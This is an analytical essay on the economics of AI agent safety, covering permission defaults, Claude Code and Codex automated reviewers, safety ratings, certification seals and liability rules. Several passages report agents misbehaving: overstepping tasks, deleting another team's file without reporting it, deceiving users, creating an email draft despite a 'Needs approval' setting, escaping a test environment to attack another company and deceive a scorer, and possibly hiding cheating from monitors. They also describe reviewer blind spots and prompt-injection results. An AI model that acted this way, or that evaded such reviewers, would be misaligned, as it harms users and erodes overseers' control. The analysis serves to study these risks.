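Someone who installs an agent and never opens its settings gets whatever protection the provider chose. A provider can change that default without a law or an agreement with its rivals.

### Why defaults change what people do

Changing a default takes effort, even if only a click. People may also treat the default as advice, assuming that the product's designers chose a sensible setting. And once people have a setting, they tend to judge the alternatives by what they would give up, which favours keeping it.

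*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between those who had to opt in and those who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was 27 percentage points.

The results varied too widely for a provider to assume that a new default will change what 27% of its users choose. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in 10, and a negative effect in 2. Effects were larger for consumer products and when the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Surprisingly, the effort of opting out made no measurable difference, but the studies barely varied it.

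*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that preselected actions had a bigger advantage when decision times were short. This seems relevant to agents, because a programmer who opens one to fix a bug probably spends a few seconds at most thinking about its permission mode.

### Two earlier security defaults

Google long hesitated to make two-step verification, its version of two-factor authentication, the default. In January 2018, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. Google engineer Grzegorz Milka cited usability as the reason the company didn't want to make it mandatory. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him asking how many people Google would "drive out" by forcing extra security on them.

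Few people opted in even after a bad experience. Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* cites research by Google and the University of California in which only 3.1% of people turned on two-factor authentication after recovering a hijacked account. These users had just seen the danger, so ignorance of the risk can't fully explain the low rate. Some may not have known that the feature existed.

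In 2021, Google planned to enrol 150 million accounts in two-step verification (2SV) automatically (Fortune, 2021). It had done so by February 2022, when Kim (2022), a security director at Google, reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that 50% fewer of these accounts were being compromised. According to 9to5Google, the comparison was with accounts that weren't enrolled, so part of the difference could reflect which accounts Google picked. Kim didn't say how many people switched 2SV off or left, but Google planned to keep enrolling people, which it probably wouldn't have done if many had left.

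Windows Vista asked users for permission before changes to the system, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. Gizmodo's *Microsoft* reports that one of the designers said Microsoft had added the feature "to annoy users", and that 88% of users left it on. Users could turn it off, but Fathi admits in *User Account Control* that the setting was hard to find.

The default kept the prompts on for most users but didn't ensure that people read them. Fathi, then a vice president at Microsoft, also reports that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain why a prompt had appeared.

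The prompts led software companies to rewrite programs that had required more access than necessary. Largely as a result, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. This made computers safer even for people who approved every prompt.

Microsoft relaxed the default in Windows 7. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that Windows 7 would prompt users only when a program tried to change the system, and no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. Users could choose among four levels, from constant notification to none. Computerworld reported that Microsoft expected 29% fewer prompts. Microsoft also redesigned the prompts, and 83% of participants in its tests could then explain why they had seen one.

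Two-step verification requires people to confirm who they are, which they can do without understanding the threat, whereas Vista users had to judge whether a change was safe. People tended to keep the default in both cases, but it protected them much better when it didn't rely on their judgement.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code at first worked much like Vista, asking before every file edit and command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated review as an optional preview for team customers, and still recommended running it in an isolated environment. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for sessions opened in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

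An action now goes through these steps:

1. Claude proposes an action, and Claude Code checks it against any rules the user has written. It ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
2. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder need no review. Programmers can usually undo such edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of their code.
3. A second model reviews nearly everything else. It compares the action with what the user asked for and considers the damage it could do.
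4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automated review resumes once the user approves an action.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that Claude couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and left out the web pages because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job by number, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

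To save time and computing, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reasons more carefully about the actions it flagged. Anthropic tested the effect of this second step in March.

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from employees' work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
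| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted two to three times as many misses to cut false blocks by about 95%. This was probably the right commercial decision. With the quick check alone, a job of 100 harmless actions would trigger eight or nine false blocks. With both stages, it has about a one in three chance of triggering any, and Claude can usually find another way without bothering the user. But the decision also increased risk, and most users will never know that Anthropic made it for them.

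### What the production figures show

Anthropic graded flagged sessions from May and June and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the result for all sessions could be different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones. At Anthropic's rates, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would contain serious harm. Automated review would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions if its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This is plausible because an agent that works for hours without stopping takes more actions that could set off a flag, though it might still do less harm per hour of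 work.

Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes changes to live systems by hand would have steered the riskiest work towards manual approval. Anthropic could remove much of this bias by randomly assigning new subscribers a starting mode, then comparing harm between the groups across all their sessions.

The productivity figures have a similar problem. Among team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted to a project). People keen on a new feature may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. Some increase is easy to believe, though, because *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

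Controlled tests provide stronger evidence. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, where everyone faced the same kind of situation, auto mode blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the reviewer in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the reviewer to known attacks.

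### Isolation and review in other agents

Codex depends more on isolation than Claude Code does. In April 2026, OpenAI added an option to have a second agent, instead of the user, approve actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox is unchanged.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

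| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Blocked, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Blocked, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with 3 times under automated review. But the sandbox had already let 93% of the actions run without approval. A sandbox can replace prompts because it limits what any command can reach, so nobody has to predict what the command will do. The sandbox can't protect the files inside it, and the reviewer never checks what the agent does to them.

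Isolation and review also work well together. When the reviewer receives many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to let the agent use specific folders or commands freely, but to avoid broad exceptions such as allowing anything run through Python. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default, but Claude can list the websites a command needs, and the reviewer can allow access to them for that command only.

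Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, tested how well the two products resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

This result is limited evidence about the reviewers because the underlying models differed so much. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's reviewer therefore had almost nothing left to stop, while Codex's stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test also excluded both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

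Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, gained automated review in November 2026. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in a sample week, command-line users approved 97.1% of Kiro's requests, almost exactly the same share as in Claude Code. They had turned approvals off from the start in 13.4% of sessions. Kiro's reviewer allows routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and asks the user about uncertain cases. Asking the user seems sensible, provided uncertain cases are rare.

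### Objections to automated review

Users may lose track of what they have allowed. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and Claude then created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by disabling the tool. Codex at least has a visible switch for automated review, but users can't set it separately for each tool.

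Automated review can be confusing even when it works. One customer on OpenAI's forum asked what triggers codex-auto-review, why its usage is so high, and whether it could be disabled. In Claude Code, the reason given for a block is usually just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This removes some interruptions that were unrelated to permissions but might have revealed a misunderstanding early.

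These losses are real but easy to overstate. A user who approved 97% of prompts, many without reading them, had little real control. Careful users have the most to lose, since they used to read each command and may now assume that the automated reviewer does it just as well.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's shared history, but the reviewer may treat the request as consent. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI's testers also misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands.

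An automated reviewer's mistakes are also less independent than people's. If a thousand programmers check commands by hand, some will probably notice a new kind of attack. If they all use the same reviewer, an attacker who finds one command that gets past it can use it against everyone. Kiro's reviewer currently runs on an Anthropic model, so the same weakness could affect competing products.

Permissive defaults can influence users just as strongly as restrictive ones. If people read a default as advice, they will take an agent that starts with full access as a sign that full access is safe. Providers have a commercial reason to make defaults more permissive, because agents that work longer without stopping are more useful and use more paid computing. Anthropic's change replaced one check with another that did better in the company's own tests. A company under pressure could announce a weaker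 check in much the same words, and few users could tell the difference. They would need figures for both misses and false blocks, preferably from someone other than the provider.

### Who sets the default

Anthropic has made the model the default reviewer, while OpenAI leaves review to the user. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends asking for approval in most tasks. New users of the ChatGPT desktop app must enable automated review or full access in its settings before they can select it. This extra step makes them less likely to choose full access by accident.

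Employers can override the provider's default settings. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. OpenAI goes further with its own staff, turning on automated review and requiring Codex to stay inside a sandbox, which rules out full access. An employer is often better placed than the provider or the user to set the rules, because it knows which systems matter.

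Experienced users sometimes override the default for particular tasks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before Claude sends his comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so they are probably more careful than most. Still, their habits make sense because they save their attention for the few actions where a mistake would be expensive or embarrassing.

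A downloaded project may include a configuration file with a setting to turn on Claude Code's bypass mode, which skips every check. Claude Code ignores that setting when it comes from the project's own files, so only the user or an administrator can turn the mode on.

A new default has the least effect on the users who take the most risk. Before the August change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Users who had made bypass mode their standard setting kept it, although Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch. For these users, inertia now favors bypass mode over automated review. The share of sessions that still start in bypass mode would therefore be a good test of whether automated review is attracting people who had opted out of permission prompts.

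### When the safer setting is also faster

Each approval prompt interrupted users and gave them a reason to switch to a more permissive agent. Automated review removes most of that reason, although running an agent with no checks is still slightly faster. In the choice model, if friction fell from $12 to $3 a month with no loss of protection, even a user who noticed only a sixth of the risk would choose the constrained agent.

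Price could still matter. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the computing the automated reviewer uses, but some business customers still pay for it. A provider that absorbs this cost makes the safer setting more attractive but earns a lower margin.

A provider is unlikely to keep the advantage of automated review to itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all introduced it within eight months, and OpenAI has published the code for its version. The developers of a permissive agent could adopt something similar without giving up much of what their users like. Users would then get better protection whichever agent they chose.

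Automated review would protect other people much less than it protects the user. It mainly checks whether the user wanted an action, and Codex's reviewer may approve a risky action because the user explicitly requested it. Refusals are still the main safeguard against a user who wants to cause harm.

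## Whether buyers can see safety and will pay for it

Automated review makes safeguards less annoying, but it doesn't help buyers tell a careful agent from a careless one. Users rarely see the accidents that safeguards prevent, so they may not pay for protection even when it is worth the money.

### A market for lemons

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) applies the economist George Akerlof's used-car example to software. In an imaginary town, 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each are for sale. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't. Buyers might offer the average value of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only the lemons stay on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000.

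Software vendors all say their products are secure, and buyers have no good reason to believe them. Often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. Buyers therefore won't pay more for protection, and vendors spend their money on new features or an earlier release. Anderson and Moore add that companies building a new platform tend to neglect security at first, because security makes work harder for the firms that write add-ons. OpenClaw roughly fits this pattern, because it tightened its safeguards after it became famous.

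In an illustrative market for agents, careful engineering costs a provider $8 a month per user and saves the user $20 of expected harm. Half of the agents on sale are careful, but users can't tell which, so they will pay $10 extra for any agent, the average value of the protection. A careful provider keeps $2 of this after its costs and a careless one keeps all $10, so every provider gains by skipping the careful engineering. Once fewer than 40% of agents are careful, the extra payment no longer covers the $8 cost. Users would have paid $8 for $20 of protection, but providers can't prove that their agents are careful.

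The strict version of this prediction has not come true, since companies known for caution are still in business and growing. Unlike Akerlof's used-car sellers, who sell one car and never deal with the buyer again, an AI provider needs its customers to renew every month and has a reputation to protect. Large customers can also run their own tests.

Users learn from repeated use mostly about things that happen often. Suppose one agent does serious damage in 1 session in 1,000 and a safer one in 1 session in 4,000. After a year at ten sessions a week, 59% of the first agent's users would have had no serious damage, compared with 88% of the second's. A year without serious damage is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

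### What a buyer can see

| Feature of an agent | When the user usually finds out |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts, refusals and delays | In the first few days |
| Quality of ordinary work | Within days or weeks |
| How often it does serious damage | After an accident, if at all |
| Whether it cheats on tasks | When somebody checks the work closely |
| Whether it leaks data | When somebody misuses the data, and often not even then |
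| Accidents that its safeguards prevented | Rarely, unless the user reads about a block |

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it takes a shortcut that makes a task look done or that breaks the task's rules. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The person who assigned the task would see only that there was more space.

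Some agents also mislead their users. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI testing organisation METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A provider or employer that monitors an agent's logs can therefore know much more about its honesty than the user does.

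Restricted agents are in a worse position than the good cars in Akerlof's used-car market. Buyers there can't tell a good car from a lemon, but a restricted agent looks worse than its permissive rival because buyers can see its prompts and refusals. Buyers who go by appearances will pay less for it. In the choice model, the restricted agent's share of new users roughly doubled when users fully perceived the risk, so information could in principle make a large difference.

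Some kinds of safety don't inconvenience users. An agent that doesn't cheat, for example, does better work without adding any friction. Most people would presumably want such an agent if they could identify one. Buyers' inability to see quality therefore probably explains more of the difficulty of selling honesty than of selling refusals, which many users would dislike even if they knew exactly what the refusals prevented.

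### What people say they would pay

Zou's survey of American users included a choice experiment in which each respondent made six choices between two imaginary AI plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company used them to train its model, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each extra dollar lowered the chance that someone would choose a plan by about 1 percentage point, while a promise of no human review raised it by 11.6 points. Dividing a promise's effect by the effect of one dollar gives the promise's monthly value in dollars.

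| Promise | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the other 38% of choices. People valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, so they did take the stakes into account.

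These sums are large compared with a $20 subscription, but respondents could assume each promise was true. A real customer can't check whether anyone reads their conversations, and would probably pay less for a promise they didn't fully believe. The estimates also leave out the option of rejecting both plans, so they describe only people who would choose a plan.

The promise respondents valued most, that staff won't read their conversations, could conflict with safety. A provider might need staff to read suspicious conversations to catch fraud and protect strangers. Respondents in Zou's experiment weren't given a reason for the review, and people might object less to a narrow check for fraud. Still, customers who pay for privacy won't necessarily pay for monitoring too.

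*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,989 Americans judged AI products with varying features. The products were for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship or romance. Purpose affected demand most, with demand highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the mode of interaction didn't. Making the product free raised interest sharply, though less for the more personal uses.

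Ash and colleagues think stigma makes people understate their interest, because respondents reported less interest than they expected others to have. Similarly, people surveyed about agents may be reluctant to admit that they want one with no rules, and may exaggerate what they would pay for a responsible one.

*Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) is the registered design for a larger experiment, planned for early 2026, in which about 5,000 people would make ten choices each. Half of the participants would have a publicly run assistant among their options. The features it names are the type of provider, performance, access conditions and price. The registry entry contains no results.

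These experiments therefore measure demand for privacy and convenience more than demand for safe action. Someone who would pay $11.20 to keep strangers from reading their conversations might pay much more or much less to keep an agent from deleting their files. A direct test would offer people agents that differ in the number of prompts per day, the yearly chance of a serious accident, and who suffers the loss. If people paid $10 to protect their own files but nothing to protect a colleague's, a provider could charge users for protecting their own files but would need another reason to protect their colleagues' files.

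### What people do when they choose

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The concerned users who hadn't paid may still have been sincere, since most plans bundle privacy with other features and some people may not have known that a more private plan existed.

Experiments with real choices are more informative. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) studied thousands of MIT students choosing a digital wallet. Students said they cared about privacy but gave up private data for convenience or a small incentive. Small incentives also sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The result about friends is especially relevant to agents because the friends bore part of the loss but had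 no say in the decision.

Athey and colleagues randomised the order in which the wallets appeared, and this also had a noticeable effect on which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. If something as minor as a wallet's place in a list can outweigh a stated preference, a permission prompt every few minutes probably can too.

Zou concludes that protecting privacy is mainly an information problem. About 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who did know used 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than otherwise similar respondents. This was twice the difference associated with one extra point of concern on a five-point scale. In Athey and colleagues' wallet experiment, however, more information about the trade-offs didn't make students any less likely to act against their stated preferences.

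The experiment is better evidence about cause and effect than Zou's study. People who already want to protect themselves are more likely to look up a company's policy, and Zou's questions about concern may not measure all of that motivation. But the students choosing a wallet faced a vague threat to their privacy, and a clear figure for how often an agent destroys files might affect people more.

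The students also gave up data more readily after seeing reassuring but irrelevant information. This is a problem for honest providers of agents, because a claim of strong security takes almost no effort to write and may persuade buyers as effectively as a description of a real safeguard.

### Trust in Claude

Zou also asked people to rank the providers they trusted. Among those who used Claude, 76% placed it in their top three, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. She describes this as trust that has to be earned through use, but acknowledges that a single survey can't establish whether using Claude raises trust or people who already trust Claude choose to use it.

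Selection could explain the whole gap. Given how many respondents knew and used Claude, these percentages imply that about 58% of those who trusted it were users, compared with 23% of those who didn't. If people who trusted Claude from the start were two and a half times as likely to start and keep using it, the gap would appear even if using it changed no one's mind. Many users had also started using it after the publicity that March, some because they admired the company.

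Claude's position is less unusual than the 35-point gap suggests. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points, but it scored 54% among non-users and so about 78% among its own users. By this measure, users trust the two products about equally. Claude did better when respondents ranked it directly against a competitor, beating ChatGPT 59% to 41% and Gemini 66% to 34%. But people who can rank both products aren't typical users either, and may have tried Claude because they were unhappy with the competitor.

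Even if using Claude raises trust, users may be learning about something other than safety. They can judge whether its answers are accurate and its manner is pleasant, and they might assume that a company that gets these things right is also careful with their data. A better study would give free subscriptions to randomly chosen people, measure their trust before and after, and ask what changed their minds.

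### Why a seal of approval can mislead

If buyers can't judge safety, an outside organisation could do it for them and award a seal. TRUSTe did this for websites' privacy practices in the early days of online shopping. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The ratings came from automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor, which signed up for websites to see how much junk mail followed and installed their programs to look for spyware. A test address given to one certified site, which offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week.

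A seal is evidence of safety only if safe products are more likely to have it than unsafe ones. This depends on who applies as well as who passes. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are safe. Half of the safe agents apply for a seal, but all 20 unsafe ones do because they have a greater need to reassure buyers. The certifier passes 90% of the safe applicants and half of the unsafe ones, so it awards 46 seals, 36 of them to safe agents. About 78% of the agents with a seal are then safe, compared with 81% of those without, even though the test is reasonably good.

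TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, because the companies it certified paid for its seals. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his findings and replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the standard was low. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails, though shoppers who saw the seal probably didn't read those rules. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

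The seals seem to have influenced purchases. Edelman cites research finding that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers. Companies also kept renewing their TRUSTe certification, which suggests that it helped, since they could easily test its effect by showing the seal to only some visitors. So a label can change what people buy even if it gives them no accurate information about safety.

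BBBOnline, a competing certification scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, did better and seemed to give a positive but limited signal. Certifying agents would be harder because providers replace their models every few months, so a certificate could soon apply to a product that nobody uses any more. Users can also turn off many of the safeguards that earned the certificate.

### Public test results

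Publishing test results for every major model means that coverage does not depend on who applies. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 sets of tests and has reports on 78 models. Its cheating test gives agents 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

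A gap that wide can't be due to chance, but many of the smaller ones could be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), so it may not differ much from models ranked a few places above or below it. The scenarios also have to contain something to exploit, so agents probably cheat less often in everyday work.

The results suggest that brand is a poor guide to how an agent will behave, because models from the same company cheated at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A buyer who trusts a company's reputation may still get one of its worse models, especially if an app picks the model for them.

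Safety rankings also depend on which danger is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers, but did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. A buyer whose agent reads email from strangers should probably care more about hidden instructions, while one who leaves an agent alone with a large coding project should care more about cheating.

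The tracker is too new for sales figures to show whether it has changed what people buy. Businesses seem the most likely to use it, since they can choose a model from a table and have someone whose job is to read it. For individuals to use it, the results would have to appear where they choose a model, in a form they could understand in a few seconds. Even if buyers ignore the tracker, developers may fix their models to avoid appearing at the bottom of a public list.

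These ratings, like the tests Amodei wants governments to require, cover the model but not the software around it. A model with an excellent score could still delete a shared folder if its user ran it with full access.

### How to game a rating

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It also pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. This is a better arrangement than TRUSTe's, but Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, so it still has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

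A model can also cheat on the test. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved a task by finding information they weren't meant to have. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

UK AISI, Britain's AI security institute, uses a monitor model to look for cheating in its test records and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If a provider trains its model to get a low cheating score, the model might learn to cheat less or to hide its cheating better, and the published number would improve either way.

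With 17 sets of tests, a provider can also advertise whichever one its model happens to win. If 20 equally good models took 17 unrelated tests, each model would have a 58% chance of coming first in at least one by luck. An agent that declines difficult jobs also has fewer opportunities to cheat, so buyers need to see how much work it completed alongside its score.

Paying people to find new weaknesses makes a rating harder to game, because developers can't tailor a model to attacks that nobody has invented yet. Anderson and Moore describe markets in which companies buy reports of unknown software flaws. If flaws in one product are more expensive to find, that product is probably more secure. Gray Swan's public competitions work on a similar principle and have paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 competition, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break models'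 safeguards, with a success rate per attempt of 0.3% for the strongest model and 11.4% for the weakest. However, the prizes also encourage people to look for weaknesses they might otherwise have left alone.

### When the rating is about someone else's safety

Buyers have little reason to pay for protection that goes to other people, even when a safety rating is accurate. Gray Swan's results for three recent models cover both protection for the buyer and protection for others.

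| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical-weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological-weapons safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An ordinary customer has a selfish reason to look at the first column, because an agent that cheats does bad work. The other two columns measure protection for other people. Anderson and Moore quote the economist Hal Varian's observation that a consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but perhaps not to stop it from attacking someone else. The same models do best in every column of this table, so a customer who chooses an agent that cheats less also gets stronger safeguards against helping with weapons. Where the rankings differ, a self-interested customer will follow the first column, and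 someone who wants help with a weapon can use the other two to find the model whose safeguards are easiest to break.

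## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A permissive agent would cost more if its provider had to pay for the damage it does. Buyers could see that difference in price even if they couldn't tell how safe each agent is. Changing who pays for harm, whether by law, contract or insurance, is called liability shifting. Banks, shops and card networks have done it several times, with mixed results.

### What American bank customers can lose

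Regulation E is the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, explains that customers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing lose at most $50. If they take longer, they can lose up to $500. If they haven't reported a theft within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, their losses from then on are unlimited.

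A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Someone who writes the PIN on the card but reports the theft promptly still loses at most $50, and the bank can't use a contract to demand more. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If a thief takes $1,000, the customer loses $50 and the bank loses $950, so the customer has much less to gain from preventing the theft.

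Customers have a reason to report quickly. In one of the CFPB's examples, a customer knows on Monday that a card is missing but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes $150. In both cases, most of what the customer owes is money that a prompt report would have saved. The rule makes customers responsible for noticing that a card is missing, which they are best placed to do, and gives banks a reason to prevent other losses.

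### Cash machines in Britain and America

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared countries with opposite rules on disputed cash withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

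Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that British banks told customers who complained about withdrawals that they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of their own relatives. Because branch staff turned complaints away, banks had no central record that could have revealed patterns of fraud. Dishonest employees could steal knowing that nobody would believe the customer. Official estimates of the error rate rose from two in three million withdrawals to one in 34,000 once customers sued, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. In *Security Economics*, he recalls that the economist Hal Varian explained this as moral hazard, with British banks growing careless because the law protected them from the losses.

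The American rule also gave customers a reason to lie, but false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. Moral hazard seems to have been much more expensive among banks than among customers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Anderson was an expert for customers suing British banks and the countries differed in other ways. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to agents, since a provider that never pays for a deleted file has little reason even to count deletions.

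### Chip cards

Until October 2015, American card issuers generally bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Card networks then shifted the loss to the merchant if the issuer had put a chip in the genuine card but the merchant couldn't read chips. If both sides had upgraded, or neither had, the issuer still paid. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the networks shifted liability instead of making chips compulsory.

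The liability shift succeeded in getting merchants to buy new equipment. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that chip transactions rose from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Visa (2019) reported that counterfeit fraud fell 87% among merchants that had upgraded and 62% among all merchants.

Hayashi's figures for counterfeit debit card fraud per $100 of in-person spending are much less encouraging. The 2023 figures come from Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026).

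| Year | Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks | Networks that traditionally use a PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.0 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 2017 | 6.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| 2021 | 9.1 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 2023 | 8.0 cents | 2.2 cents |

Visa's count also included credit cards and ended in early 2019, whereas fraud on Hayashi's first group of networks fell at first and then rose again. Criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe onto a fake card and damage its chip so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. Many American cards also work without a PIN, so chips did little to prevent fraud with stolen cards.

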